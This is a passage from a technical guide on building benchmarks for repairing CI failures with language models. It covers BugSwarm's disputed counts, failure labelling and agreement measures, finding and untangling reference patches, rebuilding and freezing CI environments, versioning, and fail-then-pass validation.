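6. the log showed a failing test;
7. the developers had changed only Java or Python files;
8. they had not changed any tests.

This left 163 pairs. Durieux and Abreu read them all and judged that 112 fixed a bug and 40 did not, but couldn't decide on the other 11. A summary elsewhere in their paper gives 146 pairs and 99 bug fixes, so the exact figure is uncertain, but either way it is a few percent of the benchmark. They also objected to the name BugSwarm, since a build can fail because of a style rule or a missing license header without any bug in the program.

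*A Note About* (Tomassi and Rubio-González, 2019) replicated the review and contested several of its claims. Durieux and Abreu had found only 2,949 pairs that reproduced five times out of five, and thought this contradicted the published count of 3,091. Tomassi and Rubio-González answered that the benchmark deliberately includes pairs that reproduce only some of the time, and that the review's query had left these out. They counted 142 such pairs, although the original paper had counted 97.

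Another criticism in the review was that 40% of the pairs repeated a failing commit. Tomassi and Rubio-González replied that this follows from using pairs of jobs as the unit. One build can run several jobs on the same commit, for example one for each Python version. The original paper had stated that the 3,091 job pairs came from 1,837 build pairs, and users could filter out the repeats.

The reply also corrected the review's storage estimate from 3,680 GB to 2,246 GB, because Docker images share many of their layers. Tomassi and Rubio-González did accept that some pairs with different commits contained identical changes. Travis CI sometimes builds a pull request twice, once by itself and once merged with the main branch, and they planned to detect these cases.

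They objected mainly to the test itself and did not offer another number in place of the 112. They had built a general collection of CI failures from which each researcher could select the relevant ones, and saw no benefit in limiting it to problems that existing tools could handle.

So the two sides were largely counting different things. Suppose Splitbill's workflow tests the program on three versions of Python, and Mira's rounding bug makes all three jobs fail. BugSwarm would count three job pairs from one build pair and one bug. A model that repairs the bug gets three successes out of three for a single repair. Durieux and Abreu are right that a pass rate over all 3,091 pairs would be misleading. The reply is correct that users can remove the repeats, but they have to know that they should.

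The 3.6% is also a poor estimate of the share of failures that make useful repair tasks today. Filter 7 exists because the tools of 2019 could edit only source code. Among the 1,767 pairs with unique failing commits, only 466 (26%) had a fix that changed only source files. Current language models can edit a dependency list or a configuration file, so this filter would now remove many reasonable tasks. Filter 8 removes fixes for obsolete tests, but it also removes real bug fixes in which the developer updated a test. Labuschagne and colleagues found that 22% of fixes changed both code and tests. For a test of CI repair in general, the number of useful tasks is probably well above 112 but below the 1,837 build pairs.

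The two teams disagreed about how many failures involved a failing test. Tomassi and colleagues found 1,425 among 3,091 pairs, while Durieux and Abreu found 1,838 among 2,949 of the same pairs. Both teams used programs to search the logs. They may have defined a test failure differently, or one program may have missed some.

BugSwarm is still in use. *CI-Bench* (Nabil, Zhu and Rubio-González, 2026) used 100 of its failures to test three repair systems, each of which guides a language model through the repair. SWE-Agent produced correct patches for up to 36% of the failures, Agentless for up to 32% and AutoCodeRover for up to 13%. The underlying models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, all from 2024, so the best models of late 2026 would probably do far better.

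These rates also depend on the mix of failures. Going by the original shares, a random sample of 100 pairs from BugSwarm would contain about 46 with failing tests, while a set chosen for bug repair would contain only such pairs. The gap between 36% and 32% is four failures, too few to show that one system is better.

### Making the labels checkable

A builder can avoid much of this trouble with a written label scheme that defines each label, gives an example and explains how to handle borderline cases. Recording the symptom, cause and remedy separately also helps. For Mira's bug, these would be a failing test, a rounding mistake and a change to program code. A researcher whose tool edits only source files can then select by remedy, and one who studies outages can select by cause. The scheme should also include an "unknown" label, which seems better than forcing a guess. Durieux and Abreu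 used it for 9% of the pairs with unique commits.

Each run should allow several labels, as in CI-Repair-Bench. The builder should also state what counts as one task (a job, a build or a bug) and give the total for each. Version numbers matter too, because benchmarks change. While Durieux and Abreu were working, the number of pairs that BugSwarm's database returned varied between 2,042 and 2,949, and they recommended a new version number for every change. The reported size of CI-Repair-Bench has already changed too. *RETRACE* (2026), which uses the benchmark, describes 565 tasks from 101 projects, two fewer of each than Muna and colleagues reported.

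At least two people should label the same sample without seeing each other's answers. The share of cases on which they agree can be misleading, because two people who both choose "test failure" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each person labels 80% of the failures "test failure" and 20% "other". By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5, halfway between chance agreement and perfect agreement. A κ that low usually means the definitions need work. When a run can have several labels, the builder can calculate κ for each label separately.

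High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, since two people can share the same misunderstanding. If a program or a language model does the labelling, the builder should also measure its error rate on a hand-labelled sample that includes failures the program rejected. Suppose a program labels 300 of 1,000 failures as test failures. Somebody checks 100 of these and finds that 90 are right, then checks 100 of the other 700 and finds 5 test failures that the program missed. This suggests about 270 correct labels, 30 wrong ones and 35 missed test failures. The true total would be about 305, so the program's count of 300 is close even though about 65 failures have the wrong label.

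## Finding the fix and separating it from other changes

After classifying a failure, the builder needs the change that repaired it, which becomes the task's reference patch. Applying this patch shows that the task has a solution. Some benchmarks also compare a model's repair with the patch, or use the patch to decide which files the model sees. CI services record which commit failed and which later commit passed, but not which change fixed the failure.

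### Why the next passing commit may not be the fix

The simplest rule for finding the fix is to take the first later commit that passes the same workflow. This works if Mira breaks the rounding function and repairs it in her next commit. But if her repair includes a line that is too long for the formatting check, the workflow fails again and passes only after she shortens the line in another commit. The rule then selects the commit that shortens the line and misses the real fix in the commit before it.

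A builder can avoid this by taking the whole difference between the failing and passing versions, but that difference includes everything else that changed in between. It can even contain other people's work, because Travis CI also tests pull requests merged with the project's main version. If a colleague adds a currency menu to the main version between Mira's two runs, the menu becomes part of the apparent fix. The colleague's change may even have ended the failure.

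Developers also rewrite a project's history, which can remove the commits that CI tested. Many projects squash a pull request, which combines its commits into one, and then delete the branch. A developer may also rebase a branch, which copies its commits onto a newer version of the project and gives the copies new identifiers. Tomassi and colleagues could still obtain both versions of the code for 89% of the fail-pass pairs from ordinary pushes to a repository, but for only 35% of the pairs from pull requests.

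A failing workflow can start passing without anyone repairing the code. If a new tipping feature breaks the build, Mira may revert (undo) the commit that added it, and the workflow then passes because the feature is gone. If an outage caused the failure, the next commit after it ends can pass even if it only corrects a typo in the instructions. That commit looks like the fix unless the benchmark builder first reruns the failing one.

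The commit that fixes a bug may also contain unrelated changes, in which case it is called a tangled commit. A pull request that fixes several issues has the same problem on a larger scale. In BugSwarm, 54% of the pairs differ by at most 20 added or deleted lines, but almost a quarter differ by more than 100.

### How ComBench searches for the fix

Suppose the C++ version of Splitbill has a function called `round_down` in `money.h`. This is a header, a file of declarations that other files bring in with an `#include` line. Mira replaces the function with a new one called `floor_cents` but forgets that `split.cpp` still calls the old one. The compiler reports an undeclared name in `split.cpp`. Li and colleagues would look for the fix as follows:

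1. Collect candidates from three places: later commits on the same branch, if it still exists; commits on any branch that descend from the failing commit; and later commits by the same author on the main branch.
2. Rank them. Candidates from the same branch come first, then descendants, then the author's commits on the main branch. The ranking also favors commits that are closer in time to the failure and that change fewer files and lines.
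3. Drop any candidate that did not pass its own CI checks.
4. Drop any candidate that removes the error by deleting the file that produced it.
5. List the headers that the failing file depends on by following its `#include` lines, then the `#include` lines in those headers, and so on. Drop any candidate that changes neither the failing file nor one of these headers. For the rest, keep only the changes to those files.
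6. Go through the remaining candidates in order and choose the one that resolves the most of the original errors. Stop early if one resolves them all.

If *f* is the failing file, *D*(*f*) the headers it depends on and *M*(*c*) the files that candidate *c* changes, the files in the reference patch are

*M*(*c*) ∩ ({*f*} ∪ *D*(*f*))

The project must then compile with this reduced patch, or the task is out.

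This is much more careful than taking the next passing commit. It can find a fix after somebody has deleted the branch, and step 4 blocks an obvious workaround. Li and colleagues' claim that the search for descendants covers rebased and copied commits is only partly right. The copies do not descend from the original commit, so the search by author has to find them, and it fails if a colleague made the repair. Li and colleagues also treat descent as a guarantee that a candidate is causally relevant, but descent shows only that the later code was built on the failing version, not that this commit repaired it.

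Step 3 can remove the true fix. If Mira's repair compiles but a flaky test fails in the same run, Step 3 discards her commit. Her next commit may pass, but its changes do not include the repair. Li and colleagues apply the changes of a single commit, so the benchmark would probably lose this failure and any failure that took two commits to repair. Step 4 also rejects the correct repair when that repair is to delete an obsolete file, but it allows a revert that removes a feature from inside a file.

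### What the file rule loses

Large C++ projects have build files, such as `CMakeLists.txt`, which list the source files to compile, the libraries to use and the compiler settings. If Mira puts a function in a new file and forgets to add that file to the list, the build fails with the message "undefined reference". The fix is one line in `CMakeLists.txt`, but step 5 discards it because no source file includes `CMakeLists.txt`. ComBench searches logs for this exact message, so it can collect such errors but cannot keep their most natural fix. Step 5 also discards fixes to compiler settings and to the CI workflow itself.

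The rule can also break up fixes in source code. Suppose a repair adds a parameter to a function in `money.h` and updates the five files that call it. The rule keeps the changes to the header and to `split.cpp`, but drops the changes to the other four files because `split.cpp` does not include them. Those files no longer compile, and the task fails validation. ComBench is therefore biased toward failures that a developer could fix by editing only the failing file and its headers.

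At the same time, the rule lets in a lot of unrelated code. An average ComBench error has 204 dependent files, so a candidate can satisfy the rule by changing any one of hundreds of headers. The rule also keeps or drops whole files, so a refactoring (reorganizing code without changing its behavior) stays in the patch if it is in the same file as the fix. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some patches may contain unrelated code.

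### Adding changes until the workflow passes

Muna and colleagues start from the full diff between the failing commit and the nearest passing one. They use the failed job's log, the workflow's steps and the list of changed files to pick out the relevant changes. They then apply these changes to the failing commit a few at a time, rerunning the workflow, and keep the smallest set that makes it pass. This method can keep changes to any type of file, including build files and settings, and combine changes from several commits. It is slower because every attempt takes a full CI run. Their description of this step omits the size and order of the pieces, which both affect the result. If the pieces were whole files, for example, a refactoring in the same file as the fix would be kept.

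The smallest patch that makes CI pass may also be smaller than the intended fix. Suppose Mira's repair of the lost cent also makes the function reject a bill with zero people. If no test covers that case, the workflow passes without the new check, so minimization drops it from the reference patch. Herzig and Zeller (2013), in *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes*, describe an analysis by Dallmeier that reduced the bug fixes in two open-source projects to the changes that made the tests pass. On average, these were only about half of the changed statements. The removed half probably included both unrelated changes and repair work that no test checked.

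The reference patch can also grow later. When a package version or a CI machine disappears, Muna and colleagues update the workflow to the nearest setup that still runs. If the newer tools report new problems, the team adds the code changes that fix them to the reference patch, which may then include edits the original developer never made. They describe their reference patches as an approximation of the minimal change, which is fair.

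### One commit, four reference patches

Back in the C++ version of Splitbill, `floor_cents` returns a whole number of cents, whereas the old function returned dollars. Mira's next commit does three things:

- **Fix:** in `split.cpp`, one line now calls `floor_cents`, and a new line after it divides the result by 100 to get dollars.
- **Refactoring:** also in `split.cpp`, she renames the list `res` to `shares`, which changes six other lines.
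- **Feature:** she adds a tip calculator, with 12 lines in a new file `tip.cpp`, one line in `money.h` to declare the function, and one line in `CMakeLists.txt` to include the new file in the build.

Assume that the workflow only compiles the program. The table shows four possible reference patches and how each would affect two scores. CI-Repair-Bench's localization score counts a hit if at least one of the model's top-ranked files is in the reference patch. ComBench's exact-match score counts a model's patch as correct if it compiles and all of its changes appear in the reference patch, ignoring spaces and comments.

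| How the builder gets the patch | What it contains | Size | Model ranks `money.h` first | Model writes both lines of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the whole commit | Everything | 22 lines, 4 files | Hit | Exact match |
| ComBench's file rule | The fix, the renaming and the tip declaration | 9 lines, 2 files | Hit | Exact match |
| Smallest change that passes the workflow | The call to `floor_cents` | 1 line, 1 file | Miss | No match |
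| Separate the changes by hand | Both lines of the fix | 2 lines, 1 file | Miss | Exact match |

SWE-bench's rule would also keep the whole commit, because none of its files is a test. The file rule removes most of the feature but keeps the declaration in `money.h`, because `split.cpp` includes that header. The project still compiles because nothing calls the declared function.

A larger reference patch makes a localization hit easier. `money.h` is a hit under the first two methods only because of the tip calculator, which is unrelated to the failure. Yet a model could reasonably choose that file and repair the build by restoring `round_down`, and the last two methods would count its localization as a miss even though the repair works. A larger patch also makes it harder to score well on the share of reference files found. A model that chose only `split.cpp` would have found one file of four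 under the whole commit, and one of one after minimization.

Exact match can also accept a broken repair. If a model changes only the call, the program compiles but charges each person 333 dollars instead of 3.33. This one-line patch still counts as an exact match in all four rows, because each reference patch contains it. When the smallest patch is the reference, the complete and correct repair does not match.

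ComBench's own results point to the same weakness. When Alibaba's Qwen3-32B worked as an agent on OpenSSL, Li and colleagues counted five exact matches but only four repairs that people judged semantically correct. If both counts are right, at least one exact match was a wrong repair. Exact matching also misses many correct repairs. OpenAI's GPT-5, given the relevant files, produced 82 repairs that people judged correct but only 40 exact matches.

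The choice of patch can affect the pass rate in that setup, because Li and colleagues show the model the failing file and the files that the reference fix changes. With the file rule, the model would see `money.h` and could read the new function's name, but with a patch that touches only `split.cpp`, it would have to guess.

### How often fixes are tangled

Herzig and Zeller examined more than 7,000 commits from five Java projects, including 3,047 bug fixes. They labeled a commit only if they had no doubt, which left 549 labeled fixes, 298 of them tangled. The true rate is therefore at least about 10% (between 7% and 20% depending on the project). The rate among the labeled fixes was 54%, but that is probably too high, since a tangled commit is easy to recognize when its message mentions two tasks. Most of the tangled commits combined two tasks. Later work has not settled the figure, and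 *Atomizer* (Mao, 2026) cites estimates from 11% to 40% for commits in general.

Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020), in *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, recruited 64 people to label every changed line in 3,498 bug-fixing commits from 28 Java projects. Four people labeled each line, and a label counted if at least three agreed. Only 25.1% of the lines were part of the bug fix, while 39.6% changed tests and 14.0% changed documentation.

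In the program code, 49.2% of the changed lines were part of the fix. Another 21.7% were documentation and 7.4% were changes to spacing, which a program can filter out fairly easily. Refactorings made up 3.7% and unrelated improvements 0.6%, and the labelers could not agree on 14.3%. Herbold and colleagues estimate that 12% to 35% of the bugs have tangling that would matter for research on automatic repair, depending on what the disputed lines were.

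These are mature Java projects from one foundation, and their bug fixes may differ from typical CI repairs. The problem may also get worse as coding agents write more of the code. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified are twice as large as the developers' patches.

### People and language models as untanglers

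People find it hard to untangle a commit, which means splitting it into separate changes with one purpose each. Herbold and colleagues estimate that labelers make random mistakes on about 9% of lines of program code, but these mistakes explain only a small part of the disagreements. Labelers mostly disagreed about whether a line was part of the fix or was a refactoring or other improvement. This makes sense because the categories overlap. Herzig and Zeller point out that if a misleading function name caused a bug, renaming the function is arguably part of the fix.

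Programs also make mistakes when separating a fix from other changes. Herbold and colleagues gave the labelers suggestions from RefactoringMiner, a tool that detects refactorings. Of the 23,682 lines that it marked, the labelers agreed that 21.6% were part of the bug fix. Deleting every marked line would therefore have damaged many reference patches. Herzig and Zeller wrote a program that grouped changes using signs such as their distance apart in the code and whether they used the same variables. On commits that the researchers had combined themselves, it put about 80% of the changes in the right group when there were two tasks, but only 58% when there were four.

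Commit messages can help language models tell bug fixes from other changes. In *LLM-Based Detection of Tangled Code Changes for Higher-Quality Method-Level Bug Datasets*, Opu, Wang and Chowdhury (2025) asked models whether the change to a single Java method was part of a bug fix. GPT-4o was right 69% of the time when it saw only the change and 87% when it also saw the commit message.

The 87% probably overstates how well the model separates bug fixes from other changes in the same commit. Of the 1,764 examples, 1,457 were easy cases, where the method was either the only one changed in a bug-fixing commit or had never been part of one. The commit message alone is often enough to classify these. Only 307 came from bug-fixing commits that changed several methods, where the model has to separate the changes. In one of them, the message described a bug fix, but the method's only change was a shorter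 variable name. GPT-4o classified the method as a fix until the researchers asked it to reason step by step.

A split can also look sensible and still break the program. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, one change replaces "local" with "sqlite" in a list of storage options, and another changes the default option from "local" to "sqlite". Either change alone makes the program crash when it loads. Jiang and colleagues tested five ways to split 131 large patches written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. With four of the methods, 20.6% to 37.4% of the resulting commit series had at least one version that would not run. Splitting by file, which is also how ComBench trims its patches, failed this way in 27.5% of cases. Each series has many versions, so the risk from a single split is lower.

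The fifth method, the paper's own, ran the code after each commit. When a version failed, it reordered the commits, then asked the model to regroup the changes, and merged neighboring commits if neither worked. Every version then ran, though this only means that the testing tool could load the tests, not that they passed. Still, a benchmark builder can easily copy the idea by letting a model propose the split and rejecting any split that breaks the program.

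### Keeping both patches

A builder should publish both the minimized patch and the full diff between the failing and passing versions, so that researchers can score localization and exact match against each. If the models rank differently on the two, the scores reflect the minimization more than the models. For exact match, the builder should also require the model's patch to contain the whole fix, not just a fragment that compiles.

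Each record should say where the fix came from (the same branch, a descendant or the author's later work), which commits it spans, how the builder trimmed it, and which edits the maintainers added later. Without this, readers can't tell whether a strange patch came from the developer or from the builder's procedure. It also helps to rerun the workflow with the full patch, and then to remove each piece of the minimized patch in turn to confirm that the workflow fails without it.

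Finally, people should check a random sample, with extra cases from the less reliable search routes. For each task, they can ask whether this change repaired this failure, whether the short patch contains the whole repair, and whether it contains anything else. As with the failure labels, two people should work separately and be allowed to answer "can't tell". If they check 100 randomly chosen tasks and find 8 bad patches, the true share is probably between 4% and 15%. The builder can publish that range and correct the bad patches, or tighten the search and draw a new sample.

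## Rebuilding the original environment and keeping it working

A benchmark builder can test a reference patch only in an environment where the original failure still happens. That environment is hard to rebuild because a CI run depends on more than the project's code. GitHub starts each job from a runner image, a ready-made disk with an operating system and common tools, and the workflow then installs whatever else the project needs. Most of this software can change while the repository stays the same.

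### Why an old run is hard to repeat

Splitbill's workflow runs on a machine labeled `ubuntu-latest`. GitHub moves that label to a newer version of Ubuntu from time to time, so a rerun two years later may start with different tools. Splitbill also uses a library for printing tables, and Mira didn't pin it (specify one exact version), so the installer fetches the newest release. Even if she had pinned it, the installer could still fetch newer versions of any unpinned libraries that the table library depends on.

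Workflows can also break when an outside service closes. If one of Splitbill's tests downloads exchange rates from a website that no longer exists, the workflow fails even with Mira's fix. Workflows that need secrets fail for outsiders from the start.

It can also be unclear which job to rerun. A workflow file can give a job a matrix, a list of settings that GitHub expands into separate jobs. Sanic, a Python web framework, had a test job that expanded into 22 jobs, with five versions of Python on Linux and four on Windows. A failure may affect only one of them. Li and colleagues point out that the log also omits much of the machine's state, such as its preinstalled libraries and environment variables (settings that programs read when they run).

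### Saving a container for each run

For BugSwarm, Tomassi and colleagues stored the environment by putting the failing and passing runs into containers that imitate the CI machine. They then ran each job several times to check that the result was stable. If the container already holds every library, the task no longer depends on a package server. Nabil and colleagues could still use 100 of these failures for CI-Bench in 2026, seven years after BugSwarm came out, though they may have picked ones that still worked.

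Most of the work comes at the start. Only 5.6% of the pairs that Tomassi and colleagues tried to rerun gave the original results. The images also take up a lot of storage, 2,246 GB by the corrected estimate, or about 0.7 GB per pair. Somebody has to keep hosting them, and a test that contacts an outside website can break even if its container is perfectly preserved.

### Replaying the workflow on another computer

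For ComBench, Li and colleagues used act, an open-source program that runs GitHub Actions workflows in Docker containers on an ordinary computer. They couldn't obtain GitHub's own runner images, so they started from a public image with similar tools. For each project, they wrote commands to install whatever was missing and saved the result as a new image.

They describe the public images as version-locked, but the tag in their example ends in `act-latest`, and tags like that normally move to each new release. The saved images don't change, but anyone who rebuilds them may get different tools.

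Next they had to work out which job had failed. Their example is a job named `build (gcc, 13, mold)` in the log, which seems to give a compiler, its version and a linker (the tool that joins compiled files into a program). Their program recovers the settings as follows:

1. List every job that the workflow file could produce, including all the matrix combinations.
2. Look for a job whose name begins the same way as the one in the log. If this doesn't settle it, choose the most similar name by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits that turn one name into the other.
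3. Split the name from the log into words. For each matrix setting, choose the value that appears among the words or comes closest to one of them, and reject any combination that the workflow never runs.
4. Run act with that job, those settings, the original trigger (such as a push), the substitute image and the necessary environment variables.

This works well when job names include their settings. If a project calls all its jobs "Linux build", step 3 has nothing to match. A "13" in the name could also be the version of the compiler or the operating system. Li and colleagues will often catch a wrong guess because they keep a task only if the rerun produces the original error messages.

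Of 262 candidates, 200 (76%) passed this stage, including all 19 from OpenSSL, 105 of 115 from LLVM and 64 of 86 from RocksDB, but only 12 of 42 from Bitcoin. Some of the others may have failed because the trimmed reference patch didn't compile, rather than because of a problem with the environment. The losses made the benchmark less varied, and the effective number of projects, by the measure used earlier, fell from 3.0 to 2.6.

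GitBug-Actions also replays workflows with act. According to Muna and colleagues, GitBug-Actions has just 21 repair tasks, each covering the build and test stages of a single job. They say ActionsRemaker reconstructs environments so that workflows can run offline.

*PHANTOMRUN* (Fu, Ermedahl and colleagues, 2026) shows how much programming this kind of reconstruction can take. It studies embedded software, which runs inside devices such as sensors and controllers. The system reads a project's CI files, finds the steps that compile the code, and writes a container recipe and a build script from them. It reproduced 4,248 compilation errors from four projects. The reconstruction part is 18,642 lines of code, more than half of the system. The three projects on GitHub share most of that code, but the fourth uses GitLab and needed a separate version.

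### Rerunning on GitHub's own machines

The third option is to have GitHub run the workflows. *Long Code Arena* (Bogomolov, Eliseeva and colleagues, 2024) describes six benchmarks from the software company JetBrains, one of which is about repairing CI failures. The researchers searched the last 90 days of runs in 100 large Python projects for failed runs followed directly by successful ones. To keep the tasks varied, they took at most three branches per project, three workflows per branch and three pairs per workflow.

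They dropped workflows that needed secrets or took more than ten minutes. Then they reran the remaining pairs with and without the fix and removed those that no longer behaved as recorded. This left 77 tasks, of which 35 are pure formatting problems, 14 are one-line errors and 28 need a wider understanding of the project.

To grade a model, the benchmark uploads the model's patch to a new branch in a copy of the project on GitHub, runs the workflow there and collects the result. Bogomolov and colleagues deleted every other workflow file so that unrelated checks couldn't interfere. The models they tested are now long out of date. Even when told which blocks of code to change, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved only 17% of the tasks and the open models solved 4% to 9%.

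This method doesn't need a substitute image or guesses about the matrix. It also works for failures that a Linux container can't reproduce, such as one in the Windows tests of Tornado, another Python web framework. But every attempt has to wait for a CI run, and GitHub can change the machines at any time.

| Approach | Main cost | What can still break |
|---|---|---|
| Saved containers (BugSwarm) | Building and storing thousands of images | Hosting of the images, tests that use the internet |
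| Local replay (ComBench, GitBug-Actions) | Finding substitute images and the right job settings | Differences from GitHub's machine, rebuilt images with newer tools |
| GitHub's machines (Long Code Arena, CI-Repair-Bench) | A CI run for every attempt, regular repairs to the workflows | Runner images, packages and services that GitHub or others retire |

Saved containers, where they work, seem the best choice for a benchmark that should last several years. GitHub's machines make more sense for failures in the workflow itself, or on Windows and macOS.

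### How CI-Repair-Bench simplifies a workflow

Muna and colleagues also use GitHub's machines, but they shorten the workflows first. They keep only the failing workflow and set it to run on a push. They remove matrix settings they consider redundant and steps that check nothing, such as publishing a release. They leave the commands for installation, building, code-quality checks and tests unchanged.

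They then check equivalence by running the developer's fix in the simplified workflow, and keep the task only if the result matches the original workflow's. When they assemble the final benchmark, they also confirm that the failing commit still fails.

This check is useful, but it shows only that the simplified workflow gives the same result as the original for the developer's fix and for no patch at all. For scores to be fair, the two workflows must agree on every patch that a model submits.

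Suppose Splitbill supports Python 3.8 to 3.12 and the simplified workflow tests only 3.12. A model repairs the rounding bug with a `match` statement, which Python introduced in version 3.10. The simplified workflow passes, but the original would have failed on 3.8. The claim in the paper's abstract that the benchmark grades repairs under the original workflows is therefore too strong.

Choosing what to remove takes some care, as Sanic illustrates. In the data that Muna and colleagues published, Sanic's test workflow starts only on a push, and the job names no longer include a Windows version. Dropping the Windows jobs probably does little harm, since Sanic's original workflow ignored their errors. Dropping an older version of Python could matter much more. A builder could measure the effect of such changes by running a few hundred model patches through both the original and modified workflows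 and publishing how often the results differ.

Muna and colleagues count a task as an unsuccessful repair if its CI run can't start, so an outage at GitHub could lower a model's score.

### How quickly builds stop working

*Large-Scale Dataset of Local Java Software Build Results* (2020) reports attempts to build more than 7,200 open-source Java projects in 2016 and again in 2020. The failure rate rose from 38.1% to 59.4%. This increase does not show how many projects broke over the four years, because the researchers drew a new random sample in 2020, and less than 8% of one sample appears in the other.

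Each time, they also used the newest stable tools and the newest long-term support version of Java. After reading a few logs, they suspected that changes between Java 8 and Java 11 caused some of the extra failures. The largest group of errors came from finding and downloading dependencies in 2016 and from compilation in 2020. The study therefore measured how often old and new projects build with current tools, without any special preparation. This is still relevant to a benchmark, because a task's project must also build with newer tools when its runner image is updated.

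In a follow-up on the effect of the Java version, *Local Software Buildability across Java Versions*, Sulír, Porubän and Chodarev (2026) tried to build 2,500 projects with every version from 6 to 23. From Java 8 onward, between 30% and 44% of the projects built on each version. The researchers had expected this share to fall steadily with newer versions, but it peaked at Java 17. Downgrading from the latest version fixed 52% of the builds that failed on it.

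About 68% of the projects built on at least one version, but only 44% built on the best single version, so choosing the right version for each project helps a lot. The other 32% failed on every version and need something more, such as a missing package or a different build tool. These were ordinary projects that the researchers built without tailored instructions, so a benchmark task with a known working environment should last longer. Even so, Labuschagne and colleagues could no longer rerun about a third of their Travis CI failures.

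### Letting language models prepare the environment

Environment setup used to take much of a builder's time, and language models can now do part of it. *SWE-Factory* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among four agents, which are language models that can use tools and act in several steps. One reads the project's files and instructions, another writes the container recipe, and a third writes the script that runs the tests. The fourth applies the reference patch, runs the script and, if anything fails, sends the responsible agent the changes to make. The system also stores each working environment and reuses it as a starting point for tasks from nearby versions of the project.

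The system was tested on 671 issues from 12 projects in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, it produced 269 valid tasks (40.1%) at an average cost of $0.045 each. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it produced 225 at $0.024 each. These were cheap models from 2025, and current ones would probably succeed more often.

The cost is tiny compared with an engineer's time, but 60% of the issues still didn't become valid tasks. A builder who uses only the successes gets a benchmark of projects that are easy to install. The agents also stop as soon as the tests pass with the reference patch, so they could install library versions that the developers never used, or write a script that skips some tests. Comparing the environment and test run with the project's own CI logs would catch many such mistakes, since the logs usually show the installed versions and the number of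 tests.

### When an old task changes

Even a good environment on GitHub's machines needs repairs. In CI-Repair-Bench, these repairs can change both the workflow and the reference patch. Muna and colleagues also replace the failure logs, the model's main source of information about the task, but keep the original failure labels.

Suppose Splitbill's old formatting tool stops working and the maintainers switch to a newer one. The new tool rejects the layout of three files that the old one accepted. The model must now fix the lost cent and reformat the files, because the whole workflow has to pass. The task is harder, but its label may still be just "test failure", so the results for test failures change too.

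A few changes like this can reverse a ranking. GPT-5-mini repaired 107 of the 567 tasks, or 18.9%. If an update made 40 tasks harder and the model repaired 5 of them instead of 12, its score would fall to 100 tasks, or 17.6%. A new model that repaired 104 tasks (18.3%) on the updated benchmark would score below GPT-5-mini's published result, even though it repaired more of the updated tasks than GPT-5-mini would.

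Readers need to know which version of a benchmark a score comes from, and this is often missing. The CI-Repair-Bench data page lists 105 projects, while the paper has 103, and the page shows no version number. JetBrains Research's *lca-ci-builds-repair*, the data behind the Long Code Arena task, has 47 commits. Many may be trivial, and the latest only updated the citation, but a score reported without a commit identifier could come from any of them.

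The two benchmarks also overlap, since the first ten tasks in the CI-Repair-Bench data use the same failing commits as tasks in the older Long Code Arena. For one task, from Hugging Face's Diffusers library, Long Code Arena's reference patch edits a documentation file and a Python file, while CI-Repair-Bench's edits only the Python file. For the Sanic task, Long Code Arena's patch raises the project's version number from 23.12.0 to 23.12.1, while CI-Repair-Bench's lowers it from 23.12.1 to 23.12.0. The CI-Repair-Bench patch is probably reversed, and if so, applying it as a repair would undo the fix.

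### Freezing the environment

The builder should first pin the versions of the libraries the code uses, along with the libraries that those libraries need. For container images, a digest is safer than a tag because it is calculated from the image's contents and so always refers to the same image. Fu and colleagues record image identifiers and the time of each run for this reason. The builder should also store a copy of each image, because a digest can't recover an image that the host has deleted.

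When a project didn't pin its library versions, the builder can restore an earlier state of the package index, the online list from which the installer chooses versions. *PyPI Wayback Machine* shows Python's main index as it was on a chosen date, and *pypi-timemachine* does much the same. The Diffusers task in Long Code Arena uses *PyPI Wayback Machine* to set the index to January 10, 2024, the date of the failing commit.

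If the developer fixed a failure by moving to a library release that came out two days later, a package index frozen on the day of the failure wouldn't include that release, and the reference patch would fail. In that case it's better to freeze the index on the date of the passing run, as long as the original failure still happens with that index.

A restored index may still depend on the original server for the packages. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Package index mirrors and caches* describes how to download all of a project's requirements into a folder and install from there without the index. The builder can store that folder with the task, or install everything in a container and save the container.

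Some tests also need a fixed clock. If Splitbill has a test for a discount code that expires on December 31, 2025, the test fails every day after that, whatever the model does. Setting the container's clock to the date of the original run solves this, but it can break secure internet connections, which rely on certificates with start and end dates. A fixed clock therefore works best in a container that needs no network.

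### Checking old tasks and versioning scores

Frozen environments still fail occasionally, so the builder should rerun every task on a schedule, perhaps monthly, once on the unrepaired code and once with the reference patch. It also helps to run the reference patches on the same day as a model's evaluation. If a reference patch fails that day, the model's result on that task is not informative, and the builder can rerun the task later or exclude it for every model.

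When a task breaks permanently, the builder can retire it or publish a repaired copy under a new identifier. Either is better than changing the old task, since its identifier would then refer to two different problems. Tomassi and colleagues want datasets like BugSwarm to keep growing so that they reflect current languages and libraries, and builders can do this by adding new tasks without altering old ones.

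Each release of the benchmark needs a version number, a list of changes and a permanent copy of the data. Researchers should report each score with the version and the date of the run, for example "18.9% (107 of 567), version 1.0, March 2026". To compare models across versions, they can use only the tasks that didn't change. If that leaves too few, they need to run the older models again.

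## Checking that each task fails, then passes with the fix

Once a task has a failing version of the code, a reference patch and an environment, the builder has to show that the failure occurs in that environment and that the patch removes it. ComBench calls this check fail-fix-pass validation, and most automated benchmarks use some version of it. It catches many broken tasks but proves less than people often assume.

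### The procedure

For Splitbill, a careful version would work like this:

1. Start a fresh copy of the environment with the failing code. In a pull-request benchmark, add the test patch. Run the oracle and save the whole log.
2. Compare the log with the original failure. The same tests must fail for the same reason, or the same compiler errors must appear.
3. Start another fresh copy, apply the reference patch and nothing else, and run the same commands.
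4. Require the run to succeed, and check that the original errors are gone from the log.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4, for example three times.
6. Label a test fail-to-pass if it failed in every run before the patch and passed in every run after it. Label it pass-to-pass if it passed in every run. Leave all other tests out of the oracle.
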